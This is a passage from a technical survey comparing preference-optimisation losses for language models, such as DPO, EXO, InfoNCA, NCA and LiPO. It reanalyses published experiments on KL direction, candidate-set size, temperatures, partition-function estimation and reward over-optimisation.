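Importance weights can also make fixed pairs count as if the current policy had produced them. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) first expands the DPO loss around a score margin of zero, which gives a term that widens the margin and a squared term that limits it. When pairs come from the current policy, the squared term has the same gradient as the reverse KL penalty, up to a constant factor. When they come from μ, the gradients match only approximately, and only while π_θ is close to μ. In a four-response toy problem, the two gradients could point in opposing directions at low β.

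The remedy is to multiply each pair's update by

[π_θ(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)] × [π_θ(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. A cap on this weight limits the variance, at the cost of some bias. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, which would set a minimum instead, but the text clearly describes a maximum.)

Weighting pairs has a different purpose from the log(μ/ν) correction, which reweights responses within a set. Pair weights change how much each whole pair counts and leave the labels and the policy softmax unchanged. A policy flexible enough to fit every pair therefore keeps the same optimum, provided that training does not differentiate through the weights.

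Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model to supply the preferences and judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the alternatives reached their best win rates after 30–40% of the training data, then declined as they moved further from μ. The weighted method levelled off at a divergence of about 30 nats and did not decline. At β = 0.1, the weighted method moved further from μ than the others and had a higher win rate, so its advantage did not come simply from staying closer to μ.

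At low β, though, the method seems to work mainly by stopping training. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio π_θ/μ on the training responses fell as training progressed, and they compare the effect to early stopping. If two 200-token responses have each lost 0.05 in log-probability per token, their pair has a weight of e^−20, or about two billionths, and no longer affects training. This down-weighting, which EXO lacks, limits the harm from likelihood displacement, but it provides no signal about whether the responses that gained probability are good.

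### Estimating Z with another model's responses

When good responses are rare under μ, a stronger model can supply them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, use such a model to estimate the partition function instead of cancelling it. They draw N responses from the stronger model, ν, and compute

Ẑ(x) = (1/N) Σ_i [μ(y_i|x)/ν(y_i|x)] exp(r_i/β).

A small neural network learns to predict log Ẑ(x) from the prompt, and its parameters then stay fixed. During RL, the policy produces its own responses and trains to reduce the square of

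log Ẑ(x) + log(π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β.

This loss is zero for every response when Z is exact and π_θ = π*. FlowRL uses the same kind of loss but learns Z during RL, so errors in Z and errors in the policy affect each other.

The paper proves that Ẑ is unbiased for every N if ν covers all the responses that contribute to Z. But the loss uses the logarithm, which is concave, so log Ẑ is too low on average, by approximately

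CV²/(2N),

where CV² is the variance of a single term in the sum divided by Z². The bias shrinks as N grows, but the approximation holds only when it is small. Take a hard problem on which μ is right 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1/15, the paper's setting. Then log Z is 10.4. If μ supplies eight responses, 92% of such sets contain no correct answer and give log Ẑ = 0. The average estimate is about 1.0, so the bias is 9.4, whereas the formula gives 6.2.

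More responses from μ would help, but slowly. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) estimates the same kind of constant from reference samples. It guarantees that the error in the log ratio of target to reference is at most C√(2/M), where C is a coverage coefficient and M is the number of samples up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee requires M to be at least 4C². In the hard problem, the target makes correct answers about 100 times as likely as μ does. With C = 100, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires M to be two million. This bound is cautious, but a direct variance calculation suggests that about 10,000 samples would give a typical error of that size.

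The effect of an error in log Z depends on where the responses come from during RL. If they come from another fixed distribution, an error generally moves the solution away from π*. If they come from the current policy, π* remains a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but it may not be the minimum. In the paper's example with two responses, when the estimate of log Z is too low by 2, the loss is 4 at π* but 3.63 at another policy. The estimate log Ẑ is also biased downward.

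Ordinary RL code avoids that problem by treating the sampled responses as fixed when it differentiates the loss. The average gradient is then 2∇KL(π_θ || π*) regardless of the error in the estimate of log Z, because that error multiplies a term that averages to zero. The estimate acts as a baseline, much as ā does in EXO, but a large error still adds noise by pushing every sampled response in the same direction.

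In the experiments, estimating Z in advance made little difference compared with FlowRL. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.5%, versus 64.8% with FlowRL, for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 33.5% versus 33.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The choice of ν, the source of the responses, mattered far more. When the responses came from a 4-billion-parameter model instead of a 235-billion-parameter one, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model being trained fell from 65.5% to 37.1%, not far above its 29.7% before training.

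Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier estimates of Z, but the network that predicts log Ẑ had a similarly low validation error with either model. That error measures only how well the network reproduces the estimates, so it can be low even when the estimates are wrong. For example, if nearly every sampled response to a set of hard problems is incorrect, the estimates will be consistently too low and easy to predict.

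## What have experiments found about the losses and the number of responses?

In published comparisons, reverse KL usually does better than forward KL, and larger candidate sets usually do better than pairs. However, few of the experiments vary only the divergence or only K. Most date from 2024, and the largest model in any of them is Mixtral 8×7B, which is small by 2026 standards.

| Study | Models trained | Data | K | Judges |
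|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, Pythia-2.8B, ChatGLM2-6B | Film reviews, TL;DR, HH, instructions | 2, 4, 8 | Reward models, GPT-4, people |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Mixtral 8×7B | UltraFeedback, UltraInteract | 2 to 4 | GPT-4, people, test answers |
| Liu and colleagues | T5-large, T5-XXL | TL;DR, HH, OpenAssistant | Up to 8 | Reward model, PaLM 2, people |
| Han and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | TL;DR, HH, UltraFeedback | Mostly 2 | GPT-4, benchmarks |
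| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 0.5B to 8B | UltraFeedback prompts | Up to 5 | Ranking accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini |

TL;DR is a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. HH is a collection of dialogues from Anthropic, and the studies used its helpfulness part.

### Forward against reverse KL

Ji and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two directions of the divergence. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to make the reference policy μ, sampled four responses to each prompt from it, and scored them with a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained one copy of μ with EXO and another with the forward loss, which is the same as InfoNCA's. Both copies used the same temperatures and learning rate, so only the direction differed.

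GPT-4 compared each trained model's outputs with those of μ and with the responses people chose in the original dataset. The table gives the win rates in per cent. It includes models trained directly on preference pairs, a model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a standard RL algorithm), and best-of-128 sampling from μ.

| Method | TL;DR, against μ | TL;DR, against chosen | HH, against μ | HH, against chosen |
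|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO on pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| Forward loss, K = 4 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO, K = 4 | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| PPO | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

With four responses, EXO's win rate against μ was higher than the forward loss's by 18.5 points on TL;DR and 8 points on HH. GPT-4 judged one response per model on only 100 prompts for each task, although it saw every pair in both orders. If each prompt counts as one independent verdict, the difference between two win rates near 75% has a standard error of about 6 points. The TL;DR difference is therefore clear, but the HH difference could be due to chance.

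EXO also did better on both tasks when the reward model scored many more outputs, four for each of 512 prompts. Against μ, EXO won 97.3% of comparisons on TL;DR and the forward loss won 82.7%. On HH, EXO won 85.6% and the forward loss 79.9%. But a reward model trained on the same preferences also supplied the training rewards, so part of EXO's lead may come from fitting that model's errors more closely.

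The shared reward temperature of 0.1 may also have suited EXO better than the forward loss. Suppose four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. At this temperature, the forward loss starts with gradients of −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so it lowers the second-best response's score as fast as the worst one's. EXO starts with −3.75, −1.25, 1.25 and 3.75, which are in the same proportions at every temperature. If the real rewards had gaps of this size, the model learned mainly which response was best from the forward loss, while EXO used all four rewards. Ji and colleagues report tuning the temperature only for EXO, so we can't tell how well the forward loss would have done at a higher temperature.

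The reverse KL can't explain EXO's lead over PPO, because PPO optimizes it too. PPO is sensitive to its settings, and Ji and colleagues tried ten configurations of it on these datasets. PPO's default β was 0.1, whereas EXO's two temperatures multiply to 0.05, so the two methods seem to have had different target policies. The result still supports the practical claim that EXO is easier to run well.

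The researchers also trained ChatGLM2-6B to follow instructions, using 49,000 prompts and a reward model trained on 83,000 human comparisons. EXO led its closest competitor by 10 points when GPT-4 judged the answers and by 5 points when people did. Three people judged each pair, but the test again used only 100 instructions.

On preference pairs, EXO led DPO by even more, with a lead of 26 points on TL;DR and 15 on HH, measured against μ. Only EXO used smoothed labels. Smoothing DPO's labels in the same way would change its gradient by only 0.001 at any margin, so this probably explains little of the gap. For EXO, however, the amount of smoothing determines the strength of the gradient, which starts at −1.73 with ε = 0.001 and −1.15 with ε = 0.01. The Adam optimiser compensates for much of a constant difference in scale, but EXO's and DPO's gradients still shrink at different rates as the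 margin grows, so a shared learning rate doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Han and colleagues compared the two directions of KL divergence on pairs of responses, using smoothed labels for both losses. Their α-divergence ranges from EXO's loss (α = 0) to the forward loss (α = 1). When they trained Pythia-2.8B on HH, the win rate changed smoothly with α and was highest at α = 0.1, close to EXO. The best setting beat DPO by more than 20 points. Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the two KL divergences, was competitive.

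This is good evidence that a loss near the reverse end works better on these pairs, but weaker evidence that α = 0.1 improves on EXO itself. Han and colleagues chose α by comparing win rates on HH, which is one of the two tasks on which they then report its advantage.

The f-PO paper's summary table also doesn't replicate the earlier results, because its figures for DPO, EXO and PPO are copied from Ji and colleagues. It lists EXO's win rate against μ on TL;DR as 84.5%, but the original table has 88.5%. With four responses and the original figure, EXO is slightly ahead of f-PO, at 88.5% to 87.5%. EXO also leads f-PO 64% to 60% against the chosen summaries. On HH, f-PO leads by 1.5 and 3.5 points.

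For larger benchmarks, Han and colleagues replaced the policy score with SimPO's, a pairwise method that uses average log-probability per token and no reference policy. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, f-PO beat SimPO's published results by 0.6 to 2.2 points across four models. The f-PO results are the best over several values of α, a setting that SimPO doesn't have. These runs therefore suggest a small benefit from changing the divergence, but they don't test convergence to the target policy π*, because that requires the reference policy in the score.

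### Temperatures and over-optimisation

Changing EXO's two temperatures does not change a flexible policy's optimum if their product stays the same. Ji and colleagues tried four combinations with a product of 0.05 on HH. The win rates are in per cent.

| β_π | β_r | Reward model, against μ | GPT-4, against μ | GPT-4, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 57.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
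| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 52.0 |

GPT-4 preferred the third combination, the one used in the main experiments. But the win rates it gave against μ show no consistent trend, and their 7-point range is little more than one standard error of the difference between two win rates. The range is also nearly as large as the 8-point gap between EXO and the forward loss on HH. Dividing β differently between the two temperatures may therefore matter about as much on that dataset as reversing the KL, or both differences may be mostly noise.

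The reward model's evaluation improves slightly as β_π falls. Ji and colleagues conclude that a small β_π makes over-optimisation more likely, and they recommend a moderate β_π with a low β_r. Over-optimisation is clearer in their other test, which fixed β_r at 0.1. As β_π fell, the win rate judged by the reward model kept rising, but the win rate judged by GPT-4 began to fall below β_π = 0.5. In this test β also fell, from 0.05 at β_π = 0.5 to 0.01 at β_π = 0.1. When β stayed constant, GPT-4's evaluation did not worsen steadily, so the lower β is a more likely cause of the decline than the lower β_π.

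The main results show the same gap between the reward model and GPT-4. On HH, EXO's win rate against the human-chosen responses was 87.2% under the reward model and 60% under GPT-4. For best-of-128 sampling, the rates were 98.2% and 63%. Some of this gap may be ordinary disagreement between judges. On TL;DR, though, best-of-128's win rate against μ was higher than EXO's under the reward model (99.3% versus 97.3%) but lower under GPT-4, which is what over-optimisation would produce.

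Chen and colleagues varied both temperatures for InfoNCA, with β_r between 0.01 and 3.33 and β_π between 0.0003 and 1. The results depended more on β_π than on β_r. A one-point lead in the ratings multiplies a response's odds in the labels by e^100 at the lowest β_r and by 1.35 at the highest. These very different labels gave fairly similar scores, which suggests that the size of the reward gaps contributed little to InfoNCA's performance on this dataset.

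Removing the reference policy by replacing the log ratio with β_π log π_θ lowered InfoNCA's score on MT-bench from 7.63 to 4.65, below the untrained model's 6.45. MT-bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. The policy's KL divergence from μ rose from 0.47 to 4.39. Adding a supervised loss brought the score back up to 7.15. This supports the decision by Song and colleagues to include such a loss in PRO, their ranking method without a reference policy.

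### Does a larger candidate set help?

In the main InfoNCA experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. Their ordinary DPO baseline used only the best response and one of the other three, chosen at random. They also ran DPO on the best response paired with each of the other three, and on all six possible pairs.

| Method | MT-bench score | AlpacaEval win rate | Human preference over ordinary DPO |
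|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA had the best scores on both automatic benchmarks, but the human judges slightly preferred three-pair DPO. The human percentages are all multiples of 1/160, which would fit one verdict on each of the two turns in the 80 MT-bench questions. If so, the difference between 58.1% and 56.9% is two verdicts, and each figure would have a standard error of about 4 points. The human results would then be too imprecise to rank InfoNCA, NCA and three-pair DPO.

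One reason InfoNCA and three-pair DPO behave alike is that their first gradients point in the same direction. At the default reward temperature, InfoNCA's labels are nearly hard, so its first gradients are −0.75 for the best response and 0.25 for each of the others. Three-pair DPO's are twice as large, at −1.5 and 0.5. The losses differ later in training. InfoNCA's gradient concentrates on whichever rejected response has the highest score, because the four responses share one softmax, while three-pair DPO treats each comparison separately.

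Chen and colleagues attribute InfoNCA's advantage to its guarantee of converging to the target policy, which they say DPO on combinations of pairs lacks. This argument is weak when the labels are nearly hard, because one epoch of training is unlikely to get close to such an extreme optimum.

They also changed K directly. They always kept the best response and added one or two worse ones.

| K | InfoNCA, MT-bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, MT-bench | NCA, AlpacaEval |
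|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.38 | 90.7% | 7.32 | 89.9% |
| 3 | 7.59 | 90.2% | 7.33 | 90.3% |
| 4 | 7.63 | 92.4% | 7.52 | 90.3% |

At K = 2, InfoNCA with nearly hard labels is almost the same method as ordinary DPO, and its MT-bench score of 7.38 is close to DPO's 7.34. InfoNCA therefore gains nearly all of its lead on that benchmark when the loss includes the third and fourth responses. This is the study's best evidence for using more than two responses, and it doesn't depend on soft labels.

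The experiment shows that additional examples of worse responses can be useful. It does not show that a larger K gives a better estimate of the partition function, although Chen and colleagues suggest this, because the candidates were not random samples from μ. Various other models wrote them, and the best response was always in the set. Four responses per prompt also contain twice as much text as two. None of these studies tests whether a developer with a fixed budget should use four responses to each of 10,000 prompts or two responses to each of 20,000.

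Ji and colleagues got a different result for the forward loss. In their sentiment task, GPT-2 Large completed the openings of film reviews, and a classifier supplied the true reward for positive completions. The policies learned from a separate model's estimates of the reward. They plotted the true reward against each policy's KL divergence from μ, so a policy could not look better merely by moving further from μ. EXO's curve changed little between K = 4 and K = 8, which they interpret as convergence. With K = 4, the forward loss did better than DPO trained on pairs, but it did worse with K = 8 than with K = 4.

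They attribute the decline to forward KL's tendency to spread probability over all the target's modes. This can happen if the policy can't match the target, but forward KL doesn't generally cause a decline. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a larger K improved the RL objective under both losses. Reward errors are another possible explanation. The labels were probably close to hard in this task, since β_r was again 0.1, and with eight candidates the top label is more likely to go to a response whose reward the reward model has overestimated. But EXO learned from the same kind of rewards without getting worse, so the errors would have to harm the forward loss more. A run at a higher reward temperature could distinguish these explanations.

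Longer lists of responses have also improved results with ranking losses. Liu and colleagues sampled up to eight responses from μ for each TL;DR post, and most methods improved when the lists had more than two responses. Only LiPO-λ improved consistently as the lists grew. They also found that DPO did better with all the pairs in a list than with a single pair, whereas Chen and colleagues found little benefit from using all six pairs. The studies differ in the source of the responses, the size of the lists and how they chose the single pair, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

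Haldar and colleagues varied the length of the rankings used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B. Longer rankings made the model better at ordering held-out responses and identifying the best one, with both the Plackett–Luce loss and the total-variation version of their own method, f-RPO. Tang and Feng, who judged the text their models wrote, had found almost no benefit from ranking more than the top one or two responses. The two findings are compatible because ranking accuracy also counts mistakes among poor responses, which a well-trained model should rarely produce.

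### Rankings against pairs

A ranking of five responses contains ten pairs, so researchers can train on the same preferences with either the Plackett–Luce loss, which uses the whole ranking, or ordinary DPO, which uses the pairs. Liu and colleagues compared the two using eight responses and the 770-million-parameter T5-large model. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model and PaLM 2 separately to compare the outputs with the target texts from fine-tuning. The table gives the outputs' win rates in per cent.

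| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, reward model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-label softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The Plackett–Luce loss and DPO on all pairs score about the same on TL;DR. On HH, DPO leads by about 1.5 points according to PaLM 2, which is a small lead because each PaLM 2 figure has a margin of error of about one point. LiPO-λ leads in every comparison, but its lead on TL;DR is only 1.2 points according to PaLM 2, too small to be certain. The reward model's figures may be too high for all the methods, because Liu and colleagues also used that model to label the training data and to choose the best checkpoint from each run.

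Human judges gave LiPO-λ a larger lead. On TL;DR, they chose its summary as the best of three in 40% of cases, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce. On HH, they chose its response in 27% of cases, against 20% for each of the other two. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ was still ahead by 1.4 points on TL;DR and 1 point on HH, as judged by PaLM 2.

A smaller test used three human-ranked responses per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. There were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three comparisons.

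Haldar and colleagues found a small advantage for Plackett–Luce over pairwise DPO. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from models of different ability and sorted them with a reward model. After training, they ranked fixed responses by the trained model's average log-probability per token and measured the correlation with the correct order. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.100 with DPO and 0.113 with Plackett–Luce, averaged over five training runs. For two other models, the correlation was 0.005 higher with Plackett–Luce than with DPO.

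In this comparison, both losses had the same number of training steps. If a batch contains as many pairs for DPO as rankings for Plackett–Luce, DPO learns from only a tenth as many comparisons. The result is therefore relevant to a developer who can run only a limited number of steps. It doesn't show that Plackett–Luce would still be better after both methods had used all the preferences, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues tested.

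### Why LiPO's softmax result does not refute InfoNCA

The linear-label softmax did far worse than the other losses in the table above. Liu and colleagues treat it as the method of Chen and colleagues, but it normalises win probabilities linearly instead of exponentiating rewards, so even a response certain to beat the other seven gets a label of only 23%.

If the reward model gives every comparison a probability of 0 or 1, the linear softmax and DPO on all pairs have gradients in exactly the same direction at the start of training, because both are proportional to the distance of a response's average win probability from one half. The two losses differ in how far they separate the scores. The best response has an average win probability of 0.9375, and one in the middle of the list would have about 0.5, so the softmax's target score margin between them is log(0.9375/0.5), or 0.63. At that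 margin, DPO's gradient on the pair still has 70% of its initial strength, and with hard labels it never reaches zero.

The softmax baseline's target distribution is therefore much less concentrated than those of its competitors, which by itself would lower its win rate. A policy that stays closer to μ could still do well on the RL objective, but win rates do not include the KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues' own explanation also doesn't count against InfoNCA. They say that softmax cross-entropy works best when most labels in a list are close to zero, as with clicks on search results. A low reward temperature produces such labels, and Chen and colleagues used a very low one. Testing InfoNCA would require exponentiating the rewards, trying several temperatures and comparing the policies at equal divergence from μ, and InfoNCA might still lose to LiPO-λ.

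### Losses that fix the level of the scores

NCA fixes the absolute level of the scores as well as the differences between them. Chen and colleagues compared it with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems. The comparison used K = 2 and hard labels, so it tests the form of the loss and not the number of responses.

For Mistral-7B, the average score over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics was 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. For the stronger Mixtral 8×7B, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it slightly to 57.9.

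Three sets of arithmetic word problems account for almost all of NCA's lead in average score with Mistral-7B. On one of them, SVAMP, the model scored 65.3 with NCA and 34.1 with DPO. On the coding test HumanEval, it scored higher with DPO (31.7) than with NCA (26.8), compared with 28.1 before training. With Mixtral 8×7B, NCA's advantage was broader and included HumanEval, where DPO lowered the score from 61.0 to 47.6 and NCA raised it to 62.8.

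Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA suits tasks where the preferred response is a correct answer worth imitating, and that DPO may suit tasks where the preferred response is only the better of two. In speech experiments by Vu and colleagues, NCA did better when the preferred examples were real recordings, but DPO did better when they came from a stronger synthesiser. These results fit the suggestion only loosely, since both kinds of speech were worth imitating.

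The f-RPO losses are also sensitive to the absolute level of the scores. In the reverse-KL version, a preferred response with score s adds e^−s to the loss, so the penalty grows rapidly if the response becomes less likely than it was under μ. Haldar and colleagues compared f-RPO with the Plackett–Luce loss and Mallows-RMJ by training models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 mini then compared each trained model with the same model before training on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The table gives the trained models' win rates in per cent.

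| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

The differences on the three smaller models are mostly much larger than the sampling error, which is at most about 2 points for each figure. On the 8-billion-parameter model, all the methods are close to 50%, so the advantage may shrink when the model is larger or the starting model is better.

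Haldar and colleagues also tried six divergences on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Reverse KL gave the highest ranking correlation, 0.165, compared with 0.149 for total variation, 0.093 for ordinary KL and 0.031 before training. This result isn't further support for EXO, because the policy is not one of the two distributions that f-RPO's divergence compares. Switching from KL to reverse KL in f-RPO changes how the loss treats high and low scores, but not whether the policy covers all of the target's modes or concentrates on a few.

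Even the best of these correlations is low. After training with the reverse-KL version, the small Qwen model put 56.7% of response pairs in the right order, compared with 51.6% before training and 50% by chance. It gave the highest average log-probability to the best of the five responses 28.9% of the time, against 20% by chance. A loss can thus improve a model's writing considerably even when the model's probabilities for fixed responses still predict their rewards poorly.
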